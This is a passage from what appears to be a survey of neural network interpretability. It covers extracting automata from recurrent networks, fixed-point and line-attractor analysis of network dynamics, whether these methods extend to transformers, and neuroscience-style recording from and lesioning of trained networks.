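Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) took a different approach in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, based on L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns a finite-state machine from a teacher's answers to two kinds of query. For a membership query, the teacher says whether a particular string belongs to the language. For an equivalence query, the teacher says whether a proposed machine is correct and, if it isn't, provides a string that the machine misclassifies.

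For the odd-number-of-1s network, L* might query the empty string, 0 and 1. The network rejects the first two and accepts the third. L* would then test continuations of these strings. The network accepts the strings formed by adding a 1 to the empty string or to 0, but rejects the one formed by adding a 1 to 1. So far, the empty string and 0 appear to lead to the same state, and 1 leads to another. L* proposes the two-state machine and checks whether it is correct. A counterexample would reveal a continuation that separates two strings L* had treated alike, and L* would add a state.

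This answers much of Kolen's objection because Angluin's L* algorithm separates states by their future outputs, as Kolen's definition requires, rather than by their positions in state space. Kolen himself had cited the algorithm as a reason to doubt that anyone needed neural networks to learn regular languages.

A neural network can answer membership queries by classifying the string. Equivalence queries are harder, because nobody can check infinitely many strings. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) describes how Weiss and colleagues handle them. They divide the hidden state space into regions, much as Giles did, and compare the resulting machine with the one that L* proposes. If the two machines classify a string differently, the network's own classification shows which machine is wrong. Either the string is a counterexample to L*'s machine,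 or the regions are too coarse and need splitting.

Even if the two machines agree, they may not match the network, because both could be wrong about the same untested string. The method also provides only part of what the early analysts wanted. The final machine summarises which strings the network accepts, but two networks with quite different hidden states would yield the same machine if they accepted the same strings.

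That independence from the hidden states makes the method suitable for transformers, which don't pass a single hidden state from one step to the next. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers* starts from the premise that if a network faithfully implements an automaton, it must be possible to extract that automaton. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang, Giles and colleagues, 2017) gives a more practical reason for extraction, which is that people may need to validate a model before deploying it for uses such as credit scoring or medical diagnosis.

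### Automata and circuits

Barez and colleagues write that circuit discovery in language models resonates with this work, citing circuit studies from 2023 and 2025 alongside the papers by Giles and Omlin. The comparison is fair in terms of the general aim, since both kinds of research replace a large table of numbers with a small graph that a person can follow. Both also discard detail to get that graph, and the result depends on how much the researcher discards. In extraction this depends on the choice of q, and in circuit discovery it depends on which connections the researcher considers too weak to keep.

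Automata and circuits are both drawn as graphs, but their nodes and arrows represent different things. In an automaton, a node is a state of the whole network, and only one is active at a time. An arrow shows which state the network will enter after the next symbol. In a circuit, a node is a part of the network, such as a unit or an attention head, and many can be active together. An arrow shows that one part affects another. In van Gelder's terms, an automaton describes the path through state space, while a circuit is an explanation by parts. The two-state machine correctly predicts that a 1 will switch the network from Even to Odd, but it doesn't identify the weights that make the switch.

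An extracted machine also gives an output for every string over its alphabet, whereas a circuit usually accounts for one behaviour on a chosen set of inputs. For example, the quotation mark circuit found by Gao and colleagues explains only how a model closes a string in Python code.

Automata also become unwieldy when a network tracks several independent facts. Suppose a model must remember whether the subject is plural, whether a quotation is open, and 18 other yes-or-no facts that can occur in any combination. A circuit could represent them with 20 features, but a finite-state machine needs a separate state for each combination, or 2²⁰ (1,048,576) states. Merging states won't reduce this number if every fact can affect a later output.

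Circuit researchers usually test their account of a network by changing the network, for example by deleting the nodes of a circuit. Omlin and Giles tested their machines only on new strings. They could also have stopped a network partway through a string and replaced its hidden state with another that corresponds to the same state of the extracted machine. If the machine describes how the network works, the network's answer should stay the same whatever symbols follow. Swapping in a hidden state that corresponds to a different machine state should change the answer for at least some continuations, and the machine predicts which ones.

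## Analysing recurrent networks as dynamical systems

No finite-state machine can recognise all the strings ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, because it would need a separate state for every possible number of a's. Yet some recurrent networks with only two hidden units learn to process such strings, including ones longer than any they were trained on. A finite-state machine extracted from such a network would cover only a limited range of lengths and would not show how the network does the task. Researchers therefore studied how the hidden state moves, where it settles, and how fast it approaches or leaves particular points.

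This approach treats the network as a dynamical system, in which a fixed rule relates each state to the next. *Language as a dynamical system* (Elman, 1995) proposes that words correspond to regions of a network's state space, and that grammar consists of the dynamics that allow movement between some regions and hinder it between others. The counting networks are small enough for such dynamics to be calculated numerically.

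### Fixed points and rates of growth

While the input stays constant, a recurrent network's next hidden state depends only on its current one:

h(t+1) = F(h(t))

A fixed point is a state h* that this rule leaves unchanged. Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, give the example of one logistic unit that feeds back to itself with a weight of 10 and a bias of −5. It has fixed points at 0.5 and near 0.007 and 0.993. If the unit starts at 0.51, its activation goes through these values:

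0.51, 0.52, 0.56, 0.65, 0.82, 0.96, 0.99

From 0.49 it falls towards 0.007 instead. The two outer fixed points are attractors, because nearby states move towards them, and the middle one is a repeller.

Linearisation gives the speed of this movement. Close to a fixed point, F is nearly a straight line (or, with more units, a linear map), so a small deviation d from the fixed point becomes approximately Jd at the next step. J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each unit's next activation changes with each unit's current one. For the single unit, J is the slope 10h(1 − h), which is 2.5 at the middle fixed point and about 0.07 at the outer ones. A deviation of 0.01 from 0.5 therefore grows to about 0.025 after one step and 0.062 after two.

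With more units, a deviation along an eigenvector of J stays along that eigenvector, and each step multiplies it by the eigenvalue. The deviation shrinks if the eigenvalue's absolute value is below 1 and grows if above 1. A negative eigenvalue makes the state jump from one side of the fixed point to the other at every step, and a pair of complex eigenvalues makes it rotate.

A saddle point attracts along some directions and repels along others. Suppose a saddle has eigenvalues of 0.5 and 2, and the network starts 0.08 away from it in the first direction and 0.01 away in the second. The next deviations are (0.04, 0.02), (0.02, 0.04) and (0.01, 0.08), so the state approaches the saddle along the first direction and leaves along the second. If the deviation in the second direction had started at −0.01, the state would have left the opposite way. A saddle can therefore send states that start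 close together to different destinations.

### Counting without a counter

Shrinking and growing are enough to count. Take a state that starts at 1, which each a halves and each b doubles. The string aaabbb produces these values:

1 → 0.5 → 0.25 → 0.125 → 0.25 → 0.5 → 1

The state returns to 1 exactly when the number of b's matches the number of a's. An output unit that signals the end of the string whenever a b brings the state above 0.75 is therefore correct for strings of any length. If each b multiplied the state by 1.9 instead of 2, a string with n of each letter would end at 0.95ⁿ, which is about 0.77 for n = 5 and 0.74 for n = 6. The output unit would then miss the end of every string with n ≥ 6.

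Wiles and Elman trained 20 networks to predict the next letter in strings of n a's followed by n b's, with n from 1 to 11. Each network had two input, two hidden and two output units. A network can't predict when the first b will come, but after that it should predict the remaining b's and then the a that begins the next string. After two million letters of training, four networks handled strings up to n = 12 and one reached n = 18. The others had learned to predict that each letter would repeat, which allows any number of a's followed by any number of b's.

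Wiles and Elman found that both hidden units oscillated in the network they analysed, although they had expected to find a unit whose activation rose steadily with each a. During the a's, one unit's activation swung back and forth around a fixed point in ever smaller steps. The first b suppressed that unit and released the other, whose activation swung outwards in ever larger steps until it crossed the boundary at which the output changes. Wiles and Elman compared this to winding up a spring and letting it unwind.

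They also claimed that nobody could read the count from the network's state at a single moment, just as a snapshot of a child on a swing doesn't show how many swings came before. This seems too strong. To predict a different number of b's for each count, the network must be in a different state for each, so a suitable decoder could recover the count while the a's are arriving. Once the b's start, the state gives the number still to come.

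The solution was also fragile. After three million letters of training, no network succeeded beyond n = 11, and many had gone back to predicting repetition. Wiles and Elman extended the range to n = 85 with small manual adjustments to the recurrent weights, as one would expect if the network had the right mechanism but slightly wrong rates.

### Matching the rates

A technical report from the University of California, San Diego, *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995), tested the matching of rates by linearising four such networks. It treats a run of a's and a run of b's as two separate systems, because each letter gives the network a different rule F. For each letter, it calculates the largest eigenvalue at the fixed point that governs the counting. The last column here multiplies the two:

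| Network | Longest n handled | Eigenvalue for a | Eigenvalue for b | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 16 | −0.71 | −1.46 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.24 | 1.29 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 25 | −0.64 | −1.54 | 0.98 |

In the halving example, the product of 0.5 and 2 is exactly 1. The two networks that generalised beyond the training strings have products close to 1, and their negative eigenvalues indicate that both oscillate. Network 1 counts more intuitively, with one hidden unit's activation falling during the a's and the other's falling during the b's. Its step sizes don't match, and for n = 9 it signals the end one b too early.

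The counting fixed point for b in network 2 is a saddle, and the report adds the condition that the line through the saddle in its attracting direction should pass through the attractor for a. By the last a, the state is close to that attractor, and its small remaining deviation encodes the count. The first b then pulls the state towards the saddle along the attracting direction. If the attractor for a lies on the line, the pull removes only the distance between the two points. Otherwise, the state arrives with an extra displacement in the repelling direction, which the following b's magnify along with the count.

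Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999) published the two conditions in *A Recurrent Neural Network that Learns to Count*. Four networks are a small sample, but Bodén and Blair (2003) later checked the conditions on 60 second-order networks in *Learning the Dynamics of Embedded Clauses*. All 60 had learned every string up to n = 10 and counted by oscillation. The average eigenvalues were −0.68 and −1.42, the average product was 0.96, and the attractor lay on the saddle's attracting line in every case, to two decimal places. Bodén and Blair chose only successful networks, so the comparison with failures still depends on the four networks of 1995.

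In about 15% of Bodén and Blair's successful networks, the state spiralled in towards a fixed point during the a's and spiralled out in the opposite direction from a nearby fixed point during the b's. The average absolute eigenvalues were 0.97 for the a's and 1.27 for the b's. Their product is well above 1, so the rule of matching rates doesn't cover these networks. They depended instead on the state turning through the same angle at each step in both phases, and the two angles differed by only 0.03 radians on average.

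The 1995 report also tested network 2 on strings it had not seen in training, in which more a's follow the first b. The network correctly predicted the end of aabaabbb. The halving example would do the same, because halvings and doublings cancel in any order. Rodriguez and Wiles (1997), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn to Implement Symbol-Sensitive Counting*, applied the same kind of analysis to a simple palindrome language, for which a network also had to copy and store counts. *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* extended the analysis to a range of languages.

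The counting networks rely on the same growing gaps between states that Kolen used in his objection to extraction, so they need high precision. In the halving example, ten a's bring the state within 0.001 of 0, and noise of that size would hide the count. Wiles, Blair and Bodén accept in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that noise prevents such networks from counting reliably without limit, as Casey had proved. They compare the networks to an ordinary computer, which is strictly a finite-state machine because its memory is finite, although people usefully describe it as something more powerful. Unlike a computer, which works perfectly until it runs out of memory, a noisy network becomes gradually more likely to make mistakes as strings get longer.

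Other recurrent designs can count in a way that is less sensitive to noise. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav showed that, with finite precision, long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) can do some computations that networks with squashing functions such as the logistic can't. An LSTM has memory cells protected by learned gates, and can add to a cell for each a and subtract from it for each b. The steps stay the same size, so noise doesn't swamp the later ones.

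### A search for slow points

The state of a network with two hidden units can be plotted on a plane, so an analyst can draw how it moves from every point and find the fixed points by eye. Wiles and Elman called larger networks a major challenge. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) offered a general method for analysing them and demonstrated it on networks with up to 1,000 units.

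Their networks run in continuous time, so F(x) now gives the velocity of the state x, and a fixed point is a state where F(x) = 0. The real part of each eigenvalue of the Jacobian now determines whether the corresponding deviation from the fixed point shrinks (negative), grows (positive) or lasts (zero), and the imaginary part gives the speed of rotation.

To find an attractor, an analyst can run the network until it settles, and running it backwards can find a repeller. Neither works for a saddle, which states leave in both directions of time. Sussillo and Barak therefore searched for states with low speed, by minimising

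q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

This quantity is zero at every kind of fixed point and positive everywhere else. They first ran the trained network on its task and saved the states it passed through. Starting from many of these states, they adjusted x step by step to lower q, keeping the weights fixed. They then linearised the network at each point they found, and started it slightly away from each unstable point to see where it would go.

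One of their examples has two variables:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂

dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

Both velocities are zero at (1, 0.5), (−1, −0.5) and (0, 0). At the first two points, both eigenvalues are −1, so they are attractors. At (0, 0), the eigenvalues are about 0.37 and −1.37, so it is a saddle. From (0.2, 0.2), the system moves to the attractor at (1, 0.5), but lowering q from the same point leads to the saddle.

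Sometimes the search stops where q is small but not zero. Sussillo and Barak call this a slow point and treat it much like a fixed point. Linearisation is useful there if the linear term Jd is larger than both the remaining speed and the curvature that a linear description leaves out. The San Diego report had similarly used the point where network 1's activations changed least, because that network had no repelling fixed point for b.

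### The three-bit memory

Sussillo and Barak's main example is a network of 1,000 units that remembers three bits. Each of its three inputs is usually 0 but occasionally pulses briefly to +1 or −1. The matching output must hold the sign of that input's latest pulse and ignore the other two inputs. The network therefore has to be able to hold any of eight memories, such as (+1, −1, −1), until the next pulse.

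The search started from 600 states and found 26 fixed points. Eight are attractors, one for each memory, which one can picture as the corners of a cube. A pulse that flips one bit moves the network along an edge of the cube. Another 16 are saddles that repel in one direction and attract in the other 999. When Sussillo and Barak started the network just off a saddle, it went to one of the memories, so the saddles mark the boundaries between memories. There are more saddles than edges, and some pairs of memories have more than one saddle between them. The last two repel in four directions and had no obvious use.

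Sussillo and Barak tested whether the network uses a saddle when it changes memory by varying the strength of the pulse that flips the first bit of (−1, −1, −1). After a weak pulse, the state returned to the old memory. Stronger pulses brought it closer to the saddle, until it crossed and settled in the new memory. This is much better evidence than a plot of the fixed points alone, because it shows that the boundary at the saddle determines the outcome of an intermediate input. The test covers one of the 24 possible single-bit changes.

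Training produced these attractors and saddles without anyone designing them. It adjusted only the output weights, and the network fed its outputs back to its hidden units. The reading of the symmetry detector's weights also described a structure that arose from training, but this analysis describes a network with 500 times as many hidden units, without assigning a role to any of them.

### Waves, planes and lines

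Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, set by a constant input. For each input, the network's state travelled around a loop, and they found a fixed point in the middle of the loop with two unstable directions. The imaginary part of the eigenvalues there closely matched the frequency of the wave. The match was not guaranteed, because the state stayed far from the fixed point, but the linear term remained at least twice as large as the quadratic one.

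A third network, with 100 units, received pulses of varying size and had to output the average of the last two. This required it to store two numbers, each from a continuous range. Its slow points formed a two-dimensional sheet, and the state's position on the sheet represented the two numbers. At every slow point, two eigenvalues were close to zero, so the state hardly moved along the sheet, while deviations in other directions died out quickly. The state did drift along the sheet when Sussillo and Barak ran the network for 1,000 seconds, but a normal trial lasted only about 30 seconds. A search for exact fixed points would have found only two points and missed the sheet that stored the numbers.

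They then replaced the network with its linear approximations, always using the one from the nearest slow point, and compared the effect of a new pulse with its effect in the full network. Of the two halves of the computation, the approximations reproduced storing the new pulse (mean squared error 0.0067) much better than moving the previous one into its new place (0.074).

The one-dimensional version of the sheet is a line attractor, a line of fixed or very slow points that can store one continuous quantity. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) reported such lines in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*. They had trained monkeys to watch moving, coloured dots and report either the direction of motion or the colour, depending on a cue. Recordings from the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in the decision, showed signals for both features whichever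 one the monkeys had to report, so the brain was not blocking the irrelevant feature before it reached this area.

Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on the same task and analysed its fixed points. In each context, the network added up evidence by moving its state along a line attractor. Motion and colour both pushed the state off the line, and the recurrent connections then pulled it back to a point that depended on the context.

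In a two-dimensional illustration, the line attractor is the horizontal axis, motion pushes the state by (1, 1), and colour pushes it by (1, −1). Neither input is blocked in either context, but the network ignores one of them because its effect dies out. In the motion context, deviations along (1, −1) die out, so a push from colour disappears completely. A push from motion equals 2 × (1, 0) minus (1, −1), so it leaves the state 2 units further along the line. In the colour context, deviations along (1, 1) die out instead, so a push from motion disappears and a push from colour moves the state 2 units along the line.

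The network's activity resembled the recordings in several ways, including the presence of the irrelevant signal. This shows that the mechanism is possible and compatible with the data. The resemblance is weaker evidence that the monkeys' brains use this mechanism, because the researchers could calculate the Jacobian for the network but not for the brain, and a different mechanism might produce similar activity.

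Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to language in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. Their networks processed reviews word by word and classified them as favourable or unfavourable. In several recurrent designs, including LSTMs, the state moved along an approximate line attractor. Favourable words pushed it one way and unfavourable words the other, and its position at the end of the review determined the answer. This is a simple account of networks with many hidden units, but the task is also simple, because adding up a score for each word already classifies most reviews correctly. A line attractor that only added fixed scores couldn't handle negation, as in "not good".

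### Across networks and tasks

Fixed points can also help researchers compare networks. The 2025 paper *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* notes that the geometry of hidden activations varies greatly between recurrent architectures trained on the same task. A second 2019 paper by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, *Universality and Individuality in Neural Dynamics Across Large Populations of Recurrent Networks*, found that networks with different geometry often had the same arrangement of fixed points and the same routes between them. Laakso and Cottrell's distance matrices would make such networks appear less similar than they are.

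Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained networks on 15 tasks at once in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*. When tasks had a step in common, the networks reused the same pattern of dynamics for it, such as an attractor that stores a direction. Silencing groups of units disrupted particular patterns and the tasks that depended on them. These results partly connect the description of how a network's state changes with an account of which units produce those changes.

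Exact line attractors appear to be harder to learn than approximate ones. Jordan, Sokół and Park (2021), in *Gated Recurrent Units Viewed Through the Lens of Continuous Time Dynamical Systems*, studied small networks of gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM. They found many kinds of dynamics, including stable oscillations, but couldn't train the networks to produce a continuous attractor. Sussillo and Barak's slow points are therefore useful, because a memory that doesn't drift until the task is over is good enough.

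Karuvally, Delmastro and Siegelmann (2023) describe a more serious limit in *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks*. They write that Sussillo and Barak's method becomes intractable when many of a network's dimensions fail to converge. Their networks received several vectors and then had to keep producing new ones from the previous ones, so the contents of memory changed at every step. Sussillo and Barak had deliberately chosen simple tasks and left open whether the method would help with more complex ones.

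Karuvally and colleagues linearised such networks and looked for groups of directions that act as slots for the stored vectors, rather than tracing movement between fixed points. In their account, the recurrent weights copy each slot's contents into the next slot at every step and fill the last slot with the newly computed vector. They predicted the eigenvalues this would require. Wherever they could compare the two, the angles of the learned eigenvalues differed from the predicted angles by about 0.01 on average or less. They couldn't make this comparison for some smaller networks, including one set that performed well but stored its variables in overlapping directions.

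Current recurrent language models pose a different problem. Many of them, such as Mamba (2023), update each memory value by a rule of the form

h(t) = a·h(t−1) + b

where a and b depend on the current input and a lies between 0 and 1. With the layer's input held constant, h always approaches the single fixed point b/(1 − a). Such a layer has one attractor for each input and no saddles, so it can't store three bits in eight attractors as Sussillo and Barak's network did. It can only set a close to 1 until the next pulse, so that the old value fades slowly. A map of its fixed points would say little about the computation, most of which lies in how a and b change from word to word.

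### Whether the method extends to transformers

In a 2025 post, *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, the interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey listed Sussillo and Barak's paper among early work that the field may have overlooked even though it was very mechanistic. Adam Shai, commenting on the post, thought a better explanation for the neglect was that the method is "fundamentally only applicable to recurrent systems" and probably impossible to apply to a standard convolutional network, the usual design for image recognition at the time. He added that applying it even to today's recurrent systems would take some effort.

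Sharkey called this fair but replied that recurrent networks are still fairly deep if one counts time as depth. He also pointed out that Sussillo and Barak worked at the lowest level, on weights and activations, with tools such as dimensionality reduction that interpretability researchers would recognise.

A recurrent network that runs for 30 steps does the same calculation as a 30-layer network in which every layer has the same weights and receives one new input. But the layers of a standard transformer have different weights, so a state that one layer leaves unchanged may change a lot in the next, and is therefore not a fixed point in the sense used for recurrent networks.

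For the same reason, eigenvalues no longer give rates of growth or decay. Suppose one layer turns (x, y) into (0.5x + 4y, 0.5y), and the next turns (x, y) into (0.5x, 4x + 0.5y). Both eigenvalues of each layer are 0.5, so repeating either layer on its own would eventually shrink any state towards zero. Alternating the two makes the state grow about 16-fold with each pair, although an analyst who linearised the layers one at a time would expect it to shrink.

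Recurrent networks can also have this problem when their input keeps changing, because each input gives the network a different rule for updating its state. The counting task avoided the problem by presenting long runs of the same letter, and the three-bit memory task avoided it by leaving long gaps between pulses, but ordinary text has neither.

Shai is therefore right about the search for fixed points in a standard transformer, despite Sharkey's reply. But Sharkey's point about the level of analysis holds for other parts of the work. A researcher can linearise a transformer around the activations it produces for a particular text, then multiply the Jacobians of successive layers to see how a small change early on affects the output. The result is valid only near those activations. The test with pulses of different strength also has an equivalent in transformers. A researcher can move a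 model's activations gradually from one input's values to another's and look for a point at which the answer switches. An abrupt switch would suggest a boundary like the one at Sussillo and Barak's saddle, without requiring a fixed point.

Some transformers do apply the same layers repeatedly, and the original method is appropriate for these. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 3.5 billion parameters that can run one block of layers as many times as the user chooses. When they plotted the activations over many repetitions, the states for some tokens settled towards a fixed point, while others circled or drifted steadily in one direction. Minimising q could locate the fixed points and any saddles near them. The circling states would need the kind of analysis that Sussillo and Barak used on the sine wave, and it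 is not yet known whether linear approximations stay accurate in a model of that size.

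## Recording from and damaging artificial networks

A map of fixed points describes how a network's whole state moves, but not what each unit contributes. Neuroscientists similarly want to know what each cell in a brain contributes. They can't read the brain's weights, so they record from a cell while an animal looks at different things, or study what an animal or patient can no longer do after brain damage. In the second half of the 1980s, researchers began using both methods on trained networks. Networks are easier to study this way than brains because researchers can record every unit at once and undo any damage by restoring the weights.

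### Hidden units and parietal neurons

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel set the pattern for recording experiments in 1962, when they reported that single neurons in a cat's visual cortex respond better to bars and edges at a particular orientation than to spots of light. Sejnowski and Lehky (1987), in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, recall that researchers then generally assumed these neurons detect the boundaries of objects.

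Andersen and Zipser (1988), in *The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations*, compared recordings from monkeys with the hidden units of a trained network. The neurons were in area 7a, part of a brain region that people need in order to reach accurately for what they see. The retina registers where an object is relative to the direction of gaze, but reaching requires its position relative to the body. If the head is still, the two differ by the eye position. For example, when the eyes are turned 20° to the left, an object 10° to the right of the point of gaze is 10° to the left of straight ahead.

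In the recordings, monkeys looked at nine points in turn while the experimenters moved a stimulus along with the eyes, so that it always fell on the same part of the retina. One neuron responded strongly when the monkey looked up and to the left, less when it looked straight ahead, and not at all when it looked down and to the right. A neuron's receptive field is the area in which a stimulus affects its activity. The receptive fields stayed in the same place on the retina, and only the strength of the response changed with the eyes. Andersen and Zipser described this as a product:

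response = G(eye position) × W(position on the retina)

They called the pattern of responses across the nine eye positions a gain field. In just over half of the neurons that had one, the response rose steadily as eye position shifted in one direction, like a tilted plane. No neuron responded to the same location relative to the head at every eye position. A strong response from one neuron could result from a well-placed stimulus or a favourable eye position, so the brain would have to combine the responses of many neurons to work out the location.

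The network had 100 input units for the retina and four for eye position, and it was trained to output the location relative to the head. Andersen and Zipser tested the trained network's hidden units as if they were neurons. The units' receptive fields also stayed fixed on the retina, and their gain fields were mostly close to planes. Zipser later wrote that the hidden units accounted in considerable detail for about half of the neurons in the area, which he had not expected.

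Some of this resemblance comes from the logistic function. Suppose a hidden unit has a bias of −4, the stimulus adds 2 to its input, and looking left adds another 2. With the eyes straight ahead, the stimulus raises the unit's activation from 0.02 to 0.12. With the eyes to the left, it raises the activation from 0.12 to 0.50, an increase nearly four times as large. A unit with random weights from both kinds of input could therefore have a gain field too. Andersen and Zipser compared receptive fields before and after training, and found that the most complex ones recorded in monkeys looked like those of the untrained network.

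They also needed several versions of the network to match different neurons. In some neurons, activity without a stimulus rose and fell with the response to the stimulus, as in a network with trainable biases. In others it hardly changed, as in a network with fixed biases. A third group behaved more like a network trained with a different output code. No version produced the peaked gain fields found in 22% of the recorded cells. Because they could choose among versions, a good match is weaker evidence than it would be for a single network specified in advance.

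The experiment shows that a population of such units is enough to calculate location relative to the head, and that training can easily find this solution. It doesn't show that the brain learns by backpropagation. In *A more biologically plausible learning rule for neural networks*, Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan got similar units from a network that learned by reinforcement, so the resemblance probably comes more from the task and its inputs than from the training procedure.

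### Edge detectors without edges

Sejnowski and Lehky's network is an example of how recording can mislead. They trained it to estimate the curvature of a surface from its shading, using 2,000 images of smooth, curved surfaces lit from different directions. Its 122 input units responded to small spots of light or dark, like cells in the retina. These fed 27 hidden units, which fed 24 output units that represented the amount and direction of curvature. After about 40,000 training trials, the correlation between the network's outputs and the correct values averaged 0.9.

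Most of the hidden units had receptive fields with elongated light and dark regions, much like the neurons Hubel and Wiesel had described. A researcher who recorded only the units' responses to bars of light would probably have called them edge detectors. But Sejnowski and Lehky had trained the network on images without sharp boundaries, so it could not have learned to use the units to find edges.

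Lehky and Sejnowski worked out what each hidden unit did from its outgoing connections, which they called its projective field. Some units affected mainly the outputs for the direction of greatest curvature. Others distinguished convex surfaces from concave ones, and a few helped distinguish the larger curvature from the smaller. The same three types appeared in training runs that began with different random weights. The title of their better-known 1988 journal article on the network refers to both receptive and projective fields.

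Sejnowski and Lehky's result undermines the inference from a neuron's preferred stimulus to its function, since the same preference is compatible with at least two functions. This matters in practice because experimenters can measure a neuron's receptive field much more easily than they can trace where its signals go. The network doesn't show that the visual cortex computes curvature, and Sejnowski and Lehky proposed testing real neurons with curved surfaces.

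### Preferred inputs for features

Researchers studying language models commonly run a large sample of text through a model, collect the passages that activate a feature most, and look for what those passages have in common. In image networks, they can also construct a preferred input. They start with random pixels, use backpropagation to calculate how the unit's activation a would change with each pixel, and repeatedly adjust the image x in the direction that raises it:

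x ← x + step size × ∂a/∂x

Hubel and Wiesel had no such gradient, so they found effective stimuli by trial and error. Gradients are harder to use with text because words are discrete, and a small change to a word's vector usually produces a vector that doesn't correspond to any word.

The strongest responses may also be unrepresentative. Sejnowski and Lehky pointed out that neurons tuned to edges respond weakly to gradual changes in light, and found that such weak responses carried useful information in their network. Similarly, suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on French legal documents and 3 on all other French text. The top 20 passages would all be legal documents, even though the model might use the feature mainly to recognise French. Sampling passages from the whole range of activations would show that the feature also responds to other French text.

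The projective field also has a counterpart, which researchers can study by listing the next tokens that a feature makes more or less likely, or by increasing the feature's activation and observing what the model writes. Two features that respond to the same opening quotation mark might have different effects, with one raising the score of the closing mark and the other making the model write more informally. Researchers who described these features only by the passages that activate them would mistake them for duplicates.

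### Damage to a reading network

Researchers who damaged networks often wanted to know how well the networks would still perform. Sejnowski and Rosenberg damaged NETtalk's connections and found that its pronunciation got worse only slowly as the damage increased. No single connection or unit was essential, and retraining the damaged network was much faster than the original training. This is good evidence that many units contributed to the pronunciation, but it doesn't show what any of them did.

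The kinds of mistakes a damaged network makes can be more informative than their number. People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage, may read "night" as "sleep", an error of meaning. They also make visual errors, such as reading "scandal" as "sandals", and mixed errors, such as reading "shirt" as "skirt". As Plaut and Shallice (1993) explain in *Deep dyslexia*, this combination was puzzling because standard theories divided reading into separate stages, so visual errors and errors of meaning should come from damage to different stages. Yet nearly all known patients who made errors of meaning also made visual errors.

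Results from an earlier network by Hinton and Sejnowski had suggested that a single kind of damage might produce several kinds of error. The network learned to turn 20 three-letter words into patterns of 30 features of meaning, through 20 intermediate units. When Hinton and Sejnowski removed one intermediate unit at a time, 1.4% of the network's responses were wrong.

In *Lesioning an Attractor Network*, Hinton and Shallice (1991) trained a recurrent network to go from a word's letters to its meaning, and the network developed an attractor for each meaning. They then damaged it in three ways: cutting some connections, removing some units, and adding random noise to activations, according to Guest, Caso and Cooper's *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (2020). The network made visual, semantic and mixed errors wherever the damage was. Damage near the input sometimes caused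 purely semantic errors, and damage near the output sometimes caused purely visual ones.

Wiles and Elman's single logistic unit, which has a feedback weight of 10 and an attractor on either side of 0.5, can illustrate why. Suppose the high attractor stands for the meaning of "cat" and the low one for "cot". The words look alike, so their letters put the unit at similar starting points, 0.52 for "cat" and 0.48 for "cot". In the intact network, the activation for "cat" goes through these values:

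0.52, 0.55, 0.62, 0.77, 0.94, 0.99

If damage lowers the feedback weight from 10 to 9, the boundary moves to about 0.60. The activation for "cat" now falls:

0.52, 0.42, 0.23, 0.05, 0.01

Damage to the feedback that settles on a meaning makes the network read "cat" as "cot", even though the part that processes letters is undamaged. The damage moves the boundaries between the regions that lead to different meanings. In a network with many units, some of these boundaries also separate similar meanings, and moving one of those can produce an error of meaning. The same damage can therefore cause both visual errors and errors of meaning.

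Plaut and Shallice tested whether Hinton and Shallice's result depended on details of the model. Hinton and Shallice had used a rather arbitrary rule to decide when the network's output counted as a response, so Plaut and Shallice had their network produce the sounds of words too. They also tried different architectures and a different learning procedure. They attributed the model's success mainly to its general properties, including distributed representations and attractors for meanings.

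Visual and semantic reading errors can also occur without damage. *Attractor dynamics in word recognition* describes experiments in which healthy people made both kinds of error when they tried to recognise the meaning of degraded words. A reading network made the same combination of errors after damage and when it received degraded input. Error types alone therefore can't show where the damage is, or even whether there is any. This limits what neuropsychologists can infer about the parts of the mind from patients' mistakes, and what anyone can infer from a model's output after an ablation.

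### Whether the kind of damage matters

Early researchers mostly assumed that the many ways to damage a network were interchangeable. Plaut and Shallice found the same effects from cutting connections, removing units and adding noise to weights. Guest and colleagues note that some later researchers made the stronger claim that different kinds of damage in a model correspond to different brain diseases.

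Guest and colleagues tested this with Lambon Ralph and others' 2007 model of how people name animals and artefacts. In the original study, cutting connections impaired naming in general, while random changes to the weights impaired the naming of animals more than artefacts. One of Guest and colleagues' two replications gave the same result. In the other, which used an earlier training set, cutting connections made artefacts harder to name than animals. The difference came from statistical properties of the training examples, such as the average number of features per item. Equating each kind of damage with a particular disease is therefore risky.

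In a second model, a simple recurrent network that performed routine sequences of actions, every kind of damage except shrinking all the weights had much the same effect. Researchers can't assume that either result will hold for another network. They need to repeat the damage with different random choices, since the effect of removing a tenth of the units can depend on which tenth is removed. They also need to compare several kinds of damage before attributing a deficit to one of them.

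### A measure of relevance

These studies usually removed units at random. In 1988, in *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky asked how much each unit matters, both to understand networks and to trim them. They argued that large outgoing weights are an unreliable guide to a unit's importance, because the effects of those weights may cancel out, the units they feed may already be close to their maximum, or the unit's own activation may hardly vary, in which case a bias could replace it.

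They defined a unit's relevance ρ as the network's error on the training set without the unit minus the error with it:

ρ = E(without unit) − E(with unit)

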